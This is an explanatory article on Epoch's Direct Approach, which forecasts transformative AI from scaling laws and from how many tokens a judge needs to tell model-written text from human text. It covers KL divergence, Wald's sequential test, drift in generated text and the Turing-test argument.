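# The Direct Approach: forecasting transformative AI from how long model text can pass for human text

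## What the method forecasts and where it came from

The Direct Approach is a method for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research institute that studies trends in AI, set it out in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). They define transformative AI as AI whose wide deployment would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The method first estimates how much computation would surely be enough to train such a system. This is an upper bound, because someone may find a way that needs less. The method then estimates when developers will be able to afford that much computation, which gives a date.

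### Language models, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a program that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training runs the model over a large body of human text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. When Barnett and Besiroglu wrote, the largest training run had used about 10^25 FLOP. Estimates of the training compute needed for transformative AI differ so widely that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

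The usual score for a language model is its cross-entropy loss, the average surprise per token when it predicts human text. Surprise has an exact meaning here: it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take the sentence "The dog ate my homework", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model gave the words these probabilities:

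| Word | Probability | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| dog | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| ate | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| my | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| homework | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The surprises add up to about 12.02 nats, so the loss on this sentence is 2.40 nats per token. If the sentence had ended in "sandwich" and the model had given that word a probability of 0.01, the last surprise would have been 4.61 nats and the loss 3.28. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. For the original sentence it is about 11, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eleven equally likely words.

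No model can reach zero loss on human text, because human text is partly unpredictable. Barnett (2021), in *Forecasting progress in language models*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Someone who knows the exact bias still has an average surprise of 0.33 nats per flip (0.469 bits, the unit Barnett uses). Someone who wrongly thinks the coin is fair has an average surprise of 0.69 nats. Learning more about the coin can remove only the 0.37-nat difference. For language models, the corresponding minimum is the irreducible loss, written E, and any loss above it is the reducible loss. The Direct Approach is an argument about how small the reducible loss has to become.

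A scaling law predicts the loss from the resources that go into training. The one that Barnett and Besiroglu use comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it in 2022 to the results of more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated by the fit. As N and D grow, the two fractions shrink and the loss approaches E. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the model the DeepMind team built to test it. Developers have used such curves to make expensive decisions. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, OpenAI relied on a curve relating compute to bits per word when deciding how to train GPT-4.

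A predicted loss does not show what a model will be able to do. A drop of two hundredths of a nat might separate a model that can write a sound proof from one that can't, or it might make no important difference. As recently as 2025, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues wrote in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that the field had considered it unreliable to predict task performance from scaling laws. They argue against that view and fit benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget. (They also call this a "direct approach", but it is unrelated to Epoch's.) Barnett and Besiroglu instead kept the loss and looked for a way to interpret it.

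### From a trend line to a distance

Barnett's first attempt, the October 2021 post that contains the coin example, extrapolated from past results. He collected record scores on language-modelling benchmarks from the website Papers With Code, fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, and worked out when each line would reach an estimate of the entropy of English (its unavoidable unpredictability). His main target was 0.6 bits per character, the lower of two estimates that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made in the early 1950s. The crossing dates varied widely between benchmarks. Under one way of fitting the lines, the median was June 2022 and the mean was December 2024, while the date for one benchmark was 2034. Overall, Barnett forecast a "human-level" language model some time in the mid-2020s, with substantial uncertainty.

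The weak point in Barnett's earlier post was its definition of "human-level" as a loss equal to the entropy of the text itself, with no reducible loss left over. He acknowledged that a model with that score would technically be superhuman. A straight line reaches this floor on a definite date and then continues below it, which no real model can do, whereas a scaling law flattens out as it approaches the floor and never reaches it. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that the Chinchilla law, taken at face value, implies that exactly replicating human performance would take infinite computation. Barnett came to think that his post had glossed over this problem. Human-level performance must come at a loss slightly above the floor, E, and the question became how close to E a model had to get.

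He presented the new method in a forum post on 10 February 2023, alongside the report with Besiroglu, which is dated the same month. Epoch followed with a blog post, *The Direct Approach*, and in May 2023, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, with an interactive model that let readers enter their own assumptions. Epoch kept revising that model into 2024, and different pages quote median arrival years from it ranging from 2029 to 2036, so a date from the Direct Approach is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

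In the forum post, Barnett called the framework very speculative and said the most likely outcome was that it would be useless for forecasting transformative AI. He published it anyway because he thought the existing models were probably worse.

### The contrast with biological anchors

The existing model he mainly had in mind was *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The report, usually called Bio Anchors, had become the standard reference on the subject. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 lay summary from Cold Takes, rated it the best available way to make a best guess.

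Cotra estimated the compute that transformative AI would need from six biological analogies, or anchors. One is the computation that a human brain performs during childhood. The largest is the computation that evolution performed between the first animals with neurons and humans. Three more anchors start from the computing power of an adult brain, infer how many parameters a comparable model would have, and then estimate the compute needed to train it. These three differ in how much computation each training example takes, which is small for language modelling and large for tasks where success shows only after a long time. The last anchor takes the number of parameters from the human genome. Cotra spread 90 per cent of her probability over the six, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them fall well short of the real requirement.

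Barnett (2022), in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, noted that the report's distribution gave non-negligible probability to everything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra put the spread at about 22 orders of magnitude. Barnett called the report the most useful and comprehensive one he had seen, but he doubted that such a wide distribution should change many minds. He also objected that Cotra had used single numbers for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend, which understated her uncertainty around the median date of about 2052. The 2023 report adds that models built on biological milestones tend to forecast only human-level AI and not the stages before it, so nobody can check them against the record along the way.

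Epoch's method is "direct" because it extrapolates the measured performance of AI systems. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* contrasts this with Cotra's method, which uses the brain as a proxy for that performance. Cotra had also considered extrapolating performance, but set the idea aside because it was unclear which measure to use. The Direct Approach in effect proposes one.

The new method replaced only Bio Anchors' estimate of how much compute is required. Epoch's interactive model still projects spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate when their product will exceed that requirement, much as Cotra did, but with newer data and with ranges where she used single values. Epoch AI describes Cotra's report as the closest relative of its own model. In hindsight, the part that Barnett and Besiroglu replaced was probably not where Bio Anchors went most wrong. According to *What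 Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an early 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's anchors held up rather well on average, and her largest error was in algorithmic progress, where she assumed gains of about 30 per cent a year and later data suggested about 200 per cent.

The new compute requirement was not obviously tighter at the start, either. The first distribution that Barnett and Besiroglu published put a non-negligible share of its probability below 10^25 FLOP, a level that developers had already reached without producing transformative AI, and they labelled the estimate highly speculative. They claimed that experiments could narrow it by several orders of magnitude, such as measuring how quickly people detect model-written text, or applying the method to chess and Go and comparing its answer with the compute that mastering those games actually took. They had not run either experiment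 when they published.

### Why next-token prediction is not the contest

The Direct Approach forecasts transformative AI from how long model text can pass for human text. While circulating drafts, Barnett several times encountered the misreading that the method defines human-level AI as the point where models match people at guessing the next token. His own earlier talk of "human-level" perplexity probably contributed to the confusion.

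People are bad at predicting text. Shannon's higher estimate for the entropy of English, 1.3 bits per character, came from asking people to guess the next character of a text. According to Barnett's 2021 post, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, already beat that figure comfortably. Even good readers do badly because the task requires accurate probabilities over a huge number of possible continuations, and ordinary reading and writing don't train people to produce them. If the threshold were matching people at prediction, models would have crossed it before Barnett and Besiroglu wrote their forecast.

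In the Direct Approach, humans write the text that the model imitates, and human judges try to tell the imitation from the original. A judge reads a passage and decides who wrote it, taking as long as she likes and using any tools she wants. She does not have to predict anything. A model could predict the average token better than any person and still lose track of an argument after three pages, and a careful judge would notice. The method therefore measures quality by how much of the model's writing a judge has to read before its faults show her that a model wrote it.

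### The chain from loss to date

*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) observes that the forecast depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that writing nobody can distinguish from an expert's is sufficient, though not necessarily required, as evidence of the expert's ability. The second is that models will keep improving as current scaling laws predict. Given these assumptions, the forecast takes four steps.

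1. The scaling law gives the loss that a model will reach with a certain amount of training compute. Subtracting E leaves the reducible loss.
2. A result from statistics converts the reducible loss into the average number of tokens that a judge needs in order to identify the model's writing with a stated confidence. If the reducible loss halves, as *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* explains, the judge needs about twice as long.
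3. Barnett and Besiroglu pick a task whose automation would be transformative. Their main example is scientific research, with the scientific paper as its product. They then find the training compute at which the number of tokens from the second step exceeds the length of that product, allowing for the fact that human judges are slower than ideal ones. This is the soft upper bound.
4. Projections of spending, hardware and algorithms give the probability, year by year, that developers will have that much compute at their disposal.

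## How prediction loss becomes a number of tokens

The second step of the forecast converts a model's reducible loss into the number of tokens a judge needs to identify its writing. The conversion uses a statistical test that Abraham Wald published in 1945, and for independent samples it takes a few lines of algebra. Applying it to text requires further assumptions, and most of the doubts about this step concern those assumptions.

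### Loss as a measure of evidence

A model's cross-entropy loss on human text splits exactly into two parts:

H(human, model) = H(human) + D(human‖model)

H(human) is the entropy of human text, the surprise that no model can remove. D(human‖model) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which is the extra surprise that comes from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. If p(x) is the probability of a sample x in human text and q(x) is the probability that the model gives it, then

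D(human‖model) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible samples. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree everywhere, and positive otherwise.

For Barnett's coin, which lands heads nine times in ten, the KL divergence is the extra 0.37 nats of surprise per flip for someone who thinks the coin is fair. A wrong belief raises the loss per flip by the average amount of evidence each flip gives against it. Suppose a person has either this coin or a fair one and flips it to find out which. A head is 1.8 times as likely with the biased coin, and a tail is five times as likely with the fair one. Taking logarithms, so that evidence adds instead of multiplying, gives 0.59 nats towards "biased" for each head and 1.61 nats against it for each tail. If the coin is the biased one, the average flip gives 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 nats of evidence against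 the belief that it is fair.

The Direct Approach takes E, the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla law, to be the entropy of human text, so the reducible loss is the KL divergence per token. If the fitted value of E is wrong, this divergence and everything calculated from it will be wrong too.

### The sequential test

In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a judge receives samples one at a time from one of two known sources and may stop whenever she has seen enough to decide which source it is. Barnett and Besiroglu first apply the test to an ideal observer, who knows both distributions exactly and updates by Bayes' rule.

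1. She starts with even odds, so her running total of evidence is zero.
2. After each sample she adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that sample under one source divided by its probability under the other.
3. She stops when the total reaches +B or −B and names the source that the evidence favours. For a confidence level γ, the threshold B is ln(γ/(1−γ)). At 90 per cent the odds must reach nine to one, so B is ln 9, or 2.20 nats.

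To find the average number of samples needed, suppose that the total is almost exactly at a threshold when the judge stops. A judge who always stops at 90 per cent confidence is right 90 per cent of the time, and because the thresholds are symmetrical, this holds whichever source is true. If we count the correct side as positive, the total therefore ends at B in a share γ of trials and at −B in the rest. Its average is γB − (1−γ)B, or (2γ−1)B.

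Wald also proved that this average equals the average number of samples multiplied by the average evidence per sample. (This needs a proof because the stopping point depends on the samples themselves.) The average evidence per sample is the KL divergence, so dividing by it gives the result:

average number of samples ≈ (2γ−1) · ln(γ/(1−γ)) / KL divergence

The longer derivation in Barnett and Besiroglu's appendix gives an equivalent expression once a few slips in the notation are corrected. For example, one equation has log γ where the threshold should be log(γ/(1−γ)).

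At 90 per cent confidence the numerator is 0.8 × 2.20, or 1.76 nats. The table shows the formula's results for models with reducible losses of 0.24 and 0.01 nats per token.

| Confidence | Numerator (nats) | Tokens needed at 0.24 nats | Tokens needed at 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.55 | 2 | 55 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 7 | 176 |
| 95% | 2.65 | 11 | 265 |
| 99% | 4.50 | 19 | 450 |

The confidence level matters fairly little, because raising it from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies the required number of tokens by only about 2.6, while the divergence can vary by orders of magnitude. Seven tokens are about five words, too few for any human reader to reliably identify a model. The ideal observer can do it because she knows the exact probability of every word under both hypotheses. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore multiply the result by a slowdown factor for human judges. They define a model's k-performance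 relative to a given judge as the average number of tokens that judge needs.

The approximation can be rough. For the biased coin at 90 per cent confidence, the formula gives 1.76/0.37, or 4.8 flips, but the true average, found by adding up all the possible sequences of flips, is 5.8. The formula gives too low a figure because the evidence comes in large steps, so the total overshoots the threshold. Three heads in a row bring the total to 1.76, just short of the threshold, and a fourth takes it past the threshold to 2.35. The judge therefore collects more evidence than she needs and is right about 95 per cent of the time instead of 90. The overshoot is small when each sample adds only a little evidence, as is usual when a good model differs slightly from human writing at every token.

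### From coin flips to text

Unlike coin flips, tokens depend on the ones before them. For example, "homework" is likely after "The dog ate my" but unlikely after "The dog ate my neighbour's". The judge can still add up evidence token by token if she calculates each token's probability given all the text before it. However, the average evidence per token may vary from one part of a text to another, and the derivation above assumed that it stays the same.

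Barnett and Besiroglu treat language as a stationary and ergodic process. In a stationary process, the probability of a pattern does not depend on its position, so a phrase would be as likely on the first page of a paper as on the last. In an ergodic process, averages along one very long sample match averages across all the samples the process could produce.

A process can be stationary without being ergodic. For example, someone might pick a coin at random from a drawer containing a fair coin and one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, then flip it for ever. Before the coin is picked, every flip has a 70 per cent chance of heads, so the process is stationary. But the share of heads will settle at 50 or 90 per cent, not 70, depending on which coin was picked. Human writing is a bit like this. A text that begins as a tax guide tends to remain one, so reading more of it won't show how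 people write sonnets.

Algoet and Cover's 1988 general version of the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem guarantees that, for a stationary and ergodic process, a model's average surprise over a single text converges to its cross-entropy as the text gets longer. The evidence in a long passage of k tokens is then about k times the KL divergence, so the formula still holds. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that natural language is not really stationary and ergodic, since a word may depend on words arbitrarily far back, but they consider the assumption a useful approximation. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* accepts it as a respectable simplification but asks whether it could hold for texts that report new scientific discoveries, which matters because scientific papers are the method's main example. The review also asks what collection of texts the averages are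 taken over.

Long memory breaks neither assumption, because a stationary, ergodic process can depend on its distant past. But long memory slows the convergence, and the theorem doesn't specify how long a text must be before the average settles. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the surprise of the next character falls as a model is given more of the preceding text, using four open models of between about 1 and 8 billion parameters. On ordinary web text, the surprise was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of a plateau. On poetry it seemed to level off. They also trained one of the models themselves. Its predictions from short contexts soon approached their final quality, while its predictions from long contexts improved much more gradually.

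The method uses one average loss, which combines short-range predictions that improve early in training with long-range ones that improve late. The divergence per token on page ten of a manuscript may therefore differ from the divergence on page one, and the average would hide the difference. Treating the divergence as constant looks more reasonable over shorter stretches. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tracked the loss of models on human text over about a thousand tokens and found it mostly constant or slightly falling.

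Another difficulty is that text depends on events outside it. A newspaper's report of last night's football match, for example, includes the score. A model that has not learned the score can at best spread its probability over plausible ones, so the score adds perhaps two nats to its loss, however large the model is. A scaling law fitted to such text would count those two nats as part of the irreducible loss. But Barnett and Besiroglu allow their judge any tools she likes, and a judge who has looked up the score will immediately spot an invented one.

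When the text is human-written, a judge who knows the relevant events gathers evidence per token equal, on average, to the reducible loss plus the number of nats by which knowing those events makes the text more predictable. The second term does not shrink as the model grows, so the number of tokens this judge needs stops increasing at some point, however much compute goes into training. Ignoring this term makes the compute requirement look too low and the forecast dates too early. Developers can reduce the problem by giving the model access to the same facts, which for a scientific paper include the results of the experiments, but the original scaling law measured a different task.

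### Which text the judge reads

KL divergence is not symmetric. If the coin is biased, evidence against the fair coin builds up at 0.37 nats per flip. If the coin is fair, evidence against the biased coin builds up at 0.51 nats per flip, so the formula gives 3.4 flips instead of 4.8. The evidence builds up faster in the second case because a fair coin produces more tails, and each tail is strong evidence against the biased coin.

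The loss is measured on human text, so it determines D(human‖model). A judge who reads the model's own output gathers evidence at the rate D(model‖human), which the loss does not determine. Barnett and Besiroglu give a formula for each case, but the scaling law gives only D(human‖model). Their definition of k-performance counts samples from the model, so it requires D(model‖human).

The two directions penalise different faults. D(human‖model) is large when humans write text to which the model gives almost no probability, and D(model‖human) is large when the model writes text that humans almost never would. Cao and colleagues describe the loss as a measure of coverage, because a model gets a low loss by giving reasonable probability to everything people write. Also giving some probability to text nobody writes raises the loss only slightly.

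An extreme case shows how much the two divergences can differ. Suppose a model writes just as humans do, except that at every token it has a one per cent chance of producing a symbol that no human ever uses. D(human‖model), the gap between the model's loss and the floor, is only 0.01 nats, because human text never contains the symbol and the model gives everything else one per cent too little probability. But D(model‖human) is infinite, because a single appearance of the symbol proves that the text is not human. At 90 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 175 tokens with the first divergence and zero with the second.

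On the model's output, the judge stops after 89 tokens on average, so neither answer is right. Each ordinary token is very weak evidence of a human writer, and she needs 219 of them in a row to reach 90 per cent confidence that she is reading human text. The symbol usually turns up before that, and she is wrong in about 11 per cent of trials. The formula based on the loss was too high by a factor of two, which is a small error in a forecast whose compute estimates span many orders of magnitude.

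The objection in the *Review* was about models of this kind. The derivation assumes that the judge's confidence is close to the threshold when she stops. This assumption fails if a model's output is mostly nearly indistinguishable from human work but occasionally contains a clear giveaway, like the malformed hands in some generated pictures or an unnatural move in chess or Go. The reviewer did not expect the assumption to introduce much error, and the calculation above supports him for giveaways that occur at a steady rate.

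There is also a general guarantee that uses only the direction that the loss determines. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider a judge who sees k tokens that follow a piece of human text and must decide whether they are the original continuation or the model's. (This is a different Cao.) The judge's advantage is the difference between how often she answers "model" when the continuation is the model's and how often she gives that answer when it is human. They prove that no judge can do better than

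advantage ≤ √(k · d/2),

where d is the KL divergence per token from human text to the model, averaged over the whole document. A judge who is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of text has an advantage of 0.8. Rearranging, she needs at least 1.28/d tokens, which is 128 tokens when d is 0.01.

The sequential formula gave 176, which is fairly close. Cao and Vempala's limit is for a judge who always reads the same number of tokens, while Wald's judge can stop as soon as she has enough evidence. Their limit holds for any distribution of texts, whether or not it is stationary or ergodic. It does not cover a judge who consults outside facts that the model never saw, since knowing them changes what human text she should expect. For a judge who has only the text, a low loss guarantees that short passages will be hard to identify.

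### How generated text drifts

The guarantee weakens as the passage gets longer. The limit on the judge's advantage reaches 1 at 2/d tokens, or 200 tokens for a divergence of 0.01. A perfect judge has an advantage of 1, so the loss alone gives no guarantee beyond that length.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves that even a very accurate model may generate long texts whose overall statistics differ greatly from those of human text, and gives a worst-case example. The model in the example starts by writing as humans do, but at each word it has a 1 in T chance of switching permanently to words picked uniformly at random, where T is the length of the text. If T is 1,000, this adds only about 0.001 nats per word to the loss, but 63 per cent of the texts switch to random words before the end, and on average 37 per cent of the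 words across all the texts are random.

This example is compatible with the detection formula. For a divergence of 0.001, the formula gives about 1,760 words, which is the same order of magnitude as the 1,000 words after which the gibberish begins on average. A low loss still doesn't guarantee anything about texts much longer than the length at which a judge would catch the model. Writing a whole book therefore requires a loss low enough for a text of that length.

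Braverman and colleagues then measured whether real models drift. They had four models generate more than 500 continuations of real text and calculated how uncertain each model was about each next word. A well-calibrated model should be about as uncertain in its own text as it is surprised by human text. All four became more uncertain as they went on. The table compares their perplexity on human text with the corresponding figure for their own text after 700 words. The last column converts the difference into nats.

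| Model and training text | Perplexity on human text | Same measure on its own text | Rise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| LSTM, Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer, Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2, web text | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

(An LSTM is an older kind of neural network, and the transformer is the kind that has largely replaced it. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's test data, so the first figure for that model comes from *New York Times* articles.)

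The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. During training, a model always predicts the next token of a human text. When it writes, it continues its own text, so one odd word becomes part of the context for everything after it. The two directions of divergence can therefore differ in language even when each prediction is good, because one is an average over contexts that humans wrote and the other is an average over contexts that the model wrote. Accumulating errors also mean that a model's output is not stationary, since text 700 words in has different statistics from text near the beginning.

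The drift measured in GPT-2, a small model by later standards, persists in larger models. Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on four families of models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. They fitted a power law to the gap between a model's uncertainty about its own text and its loss on human text, as a function of model size. For the older families, the exponent on prose was about zero, so larger models drifted as much as small ones. For the newer families, it was about −0.13 on prose and −0.35 on code. Cao and colleagues calculate that with an exponent of −0.10, reducing the gap tenfold would take 10^10 times as much data. By the same arithmetic, an exponent of −0.35 would require about 700 times as much.

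They suggest that the difference comes from how often rare items occur. In prose there are always more names, phrases and topics that the model saw only once in training, and it may lose coherence when it produces one. Code contains fewer of these. They acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish this explanation.

The Direct Approach predicts that halving the reducible loss doubles the number of tokens a judge needs to tell model text from human text. If a visible fault shrinks much more slowly than the loss, a judge who looks for it could keep catching models that should pass according to the formula. Cao and colleagues' results make this a real possibility for long prose, but don't show that it happens. The researchers measured uncertainty, not detection, and a model can become somewhat less predictable without a reader noticing.

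Developers already have ways to suppress the drift. The standard one is truncation, in which the program ignores low-probability tokens as the model writes and picks from the rest. This makes the text more coherent but less varied. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates Braverman and colleagues' worst-case bound in arguing for a different way of choosing tokens. Training a model to follow instructions also lowers its uncertainty, and Cao and colleagues found that the largest instruction-trained models now have too little.

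Both remedies raise the loss on human text, so the assistants that people use write from a different distribution than the one whose loss the scaling law predicts. A human reader may well find their text harder to fault, but an ideal observer could tell it from human text more easily. People sometimes use words that a truncated model would never produce, and one such word proves that a human wrote the passage. Braverman and colleagues prove that a suitable reweighting of whole texts removes the drift without raising the loss, but computing it means summing over every possible text. Cao and colleagues found a procedure that takes a feasible number of steps, but it requires another model that can accurately predict how uncertain the rest of a text will be, and they call it impractical too.

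### Judges with limited means

The ideal observer knows the exact probability of every possible human text, and no real judge comes close. Cao and Vempala's main theorem is about judges that are programs up to a certain size and examine k tokens at a time. It shows that ordinary training, which only lowers the next-token loss, can produce a model whose text none of these judges can distinguish from human text with more than a chosen small advantage.

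The proof uses a successful judge to improve the model. If a judge has an advantage of α over k tokens, one can build a slightly larger model that runs the judge on possible continuations and lowers the probability of those she would flag. Cao and Vempala show that this reduces the loss by at least α²/4k per token. For example, a judge with an advantage of 0.8 over 1,000 tokens would allow a reduction of at least 0.00016 nats. If no slightly larger model could improve on the best model of a given size by that much, then no such judge exists. The search for a lower loss removes whatever the judge could have used, so nobody has to find her or train against her.

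The condition in this theorem is weaker than the one in the Direct Approach. It requires only that a modest increase in model size would barely lower the reducible loss, even if that loss is well above zero. A model could therefore have considerable reducible loss and still pass, if detecting its remaining faults takes more computation than the judge has. To that extent, the detection formula overestimates the training needed to pass a realistic judge, because it assumes an ideal observer.

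However, the theorem is far from describing real training. It applies to recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind current language models, and it assumes that training finds the best possible network of each size, which practical methods do not guarantee. It also does not establish how much training data this would take. The size of the required model grows only polynomially with k, but its running time can grow exponentially.

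Cao and Vempala think this extra computation is unavoidable for some texts, such as one that states a large number and then lists its prime factors. A judge can check the list quickly by testing that each factor is prime and multiplying the factors together. A model that writes from left to right has to find the factors after it has written the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. A person could write such a text by choosing the primes first and multiplying them.

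## Why passing for human would give an upper bound

The detection formula uses a model's training compute to calculate how much text a judge needs to recognise the model. Barnett and Besiroglu get from this to a forecast by assuming that "indistinguishability implies competence". Their argument has four steps.

1. If a model is worse at a task than human experts, its work will differ from theirs somewhere. For example, some of its proofs will fail or its programs won't run.
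2. A judge can use such differences to tell the model's work from the experts' work.
3. So if a judge can't tell them apart over the length of the whole task, the model is at least as good at the task as the experts are.
4. The scaling law gives the training compute at which a model becomes that hard to identify. This amount is therefore enough for competence, and the smallest sufficient amount cannot be larger.

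Barnett and Besiroglu use chess as an example. Suppose each move counts as one sample, and a grandmaster has to see 250 of a model's moves, on average, before she can reliably tell its play from another grandmaster's. The vast majority of games end before 250 moves, so she will usually watch a whole game without being able to tell. If the model often lost pieces to simple tactics, she would have noticed. They conclude that the model probably plays about as well as a grandmaster, or better. The compute needed to reach a k-performance of 250 is then an upper bound on the compute needed for a grandmaster-level chess program.

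This bound would be of little use if someone had to build the program before measuring it, an objection that Convergence Analysis attributes to an imagined reader. The scaling law is supposed to solve this problem by predicting in advance how much compute the program would need.

If a judge spots a model at once, the model may be worse or better than people, and we can't tell which from its k-performance. A Go program can be far better than any human and still be recognisable because it plays moves that no human would, and many of the most capable AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are easy to recognise too.

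### Turing's game and the rock test

The assumption goes back to the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and each tries to convince her that it is the person. If she consistently fails to tell which is which, the machine passes and counts as intelligent. Turing accepted the objection that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason, but he thought the objection would not matter if a machine did pass.

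Barnett and Besiroglu cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's defence of the Turing test in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (1992). Harnad argues that someone who had corresponded with a pen-pal for a lifetime would not need to meet her to conclude that she had a mind. If a machine could write letters just as well for just as long, he says, it would be arbitrary to demand more evidence from it than from the pen-pal. The Direct Approach relies only on a claim about ability, not Harnad's conclusion about minds, so it can leave open whether a machine that does a scientist's work understands any of it.

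Other philosophers accept that passing would be sufficient but doubt that the test is useful. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, compares the test to a committee that certifies people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock with their bare hands. Anyone who managed this would surely be strong, but nobody ever will.

French explains how a well-prepared interrogator could make the Turing test this hard. Before the test, the interrogator asks a large sample of people to rate things like "Flugly" as a name for a film star or a teddy bear, dry leaves as hiding places, and the smell of a hospital corridor. She then asks both candidates the same questions and decides that the one whose answers are statistically closer to the survey is the human. French thought no machine could pass unless it had a human body and had lived a human life. An intelligent person from another culture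 might fail too.

The ideal observer in the Direct Approach judges text by its statistical resemblance to human writing. An unusual fondness for semicolons counts as evidence that a model wrote the text, just as a false theorem does. Some of the compute needed to pass the test therefore goes into copying habits that have nothing to do with competence. But the scaling law gives a finite compute requirement for any finite length of text, so forecasters can estimate how much compute is needed and when someone could afford it.

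### What makes the bound soft

The result is an upper bound because developers may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than training large models to emulate people. Barnett was not predicting that they would build transformative AI by imitation. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* describes the bound as soft, meaning that, for given parameter values, one can be reasonably confident that the compute required is no higher than the bound.

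If the scaling law breaks down at larger scales, the calculated bound may be too low. A method that needs less compute would not make the bound wrong, because the true requirement would still lie below it. The law also comes from models trained on general internet text, and scientific writing may be harder to learn. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), Barnett suggests allowing for this by, for example, adding two orders of magnitude to the compute estimate. He notes that the exponents in such laws have been very similar across different kinds of data, even where the other constants were quite different.

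Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude above the true requirement, as long as deep-learning models that generate their output piece by piece remain the dominant approach. Its interactive model lowers the requirement to allow for this gap. Barnett's estimates from 2023 differ by a similar amount. He thought that fewer than about 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough, with 2022 algorithms, to make a model roughly indistinguishable from a human over more than the length of an average scientific paper, but he centred his estimate for transformative AI on about 10^32 FLOP, with 2023 algorithms.

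### How much a passing model can get wrong

Harnad's defence of the Turing test requires the machine to be totally indistinguishable from a person, to any judge and for a lifetime. He dismissed the use of percentages in judging the test as numerology. He also considered the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for programs that try to pass as human, scientifically trivial, because fooling some judges some of the time was not the point. The Direct Approach cannot require total indistinguishability, which would take infinite compute according to the Chinchilla law. It instead uses a limited length of text and a stated level of confidence, which weakens the inference from passing for human to being competent.

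Cao and Vempala's definition of a judge's advantage helps show how common a serious fault could be in a model's papers if they pass for human. Suppose a judge checks for a serious fault that never occurs in human papers, and answers "model" whenever she finds it. Her advantage is then the share of the model's papers that contain the fault. If no judge has more than a small advantage, no fault of this kind can be common in the model's papers.

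However, a k-performance of one paper means that the judge needs one paper, on average, to identify the model. She will often have succeeded by the end of a paper, so a k-performance of one paper does not make the advantage small.

A short calculation shows how common the fault could be. If it occurs in a share *v* of the model's papers, then its absence from a human paper gives the ideal observer −ln(1−*v*) nats of evidence against the model. On average, this cannot exceed the evidence she gets from the whole paper. By the detection formula, a human paper gives her 1.76 nats on average if she needs one paper to reach 90 per cent confidence, and 0.176 nats if she needs ten. Solving for *v* gives these limits:

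| Text the ideal observer needs, on average | Largest possible share of papers with the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 paper | 83% |
| 10 papers | 16% |
| 100 papers | 1.7% |

These are worst cases, in which the model's writing differs from human writing only in the fault. Real models also differ from people in many harmless ways, such as their favourite phrases. These differences account for part of the evidence, so the fault must be rarer than the table allows.

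The examples that make the assumption sound plausible tend to include a safety margin. In the chess case, 250 moves is more than two typical games. Convergence Analysis imagines papers of under 100 pages and a judge who needs 1,000 pages, and *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* describes a model that takes multiple papers to identify. But the threshold Barnett and Besiroglu suggest for the forecast is about the length of one average paper. A longer threshold would make it safer to infer competence, but would also raise the compute requirement and delay the forecast date.

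### Judges who can be fooled

An incompetent model may fool a person indefinitely, even though it can't fool the ideal observer for long. Suppose a model writes a paper whose main result comes from an error in the statistical analysis, and the paper doesn't include the data. A human reviewer may have no way of finding the error.

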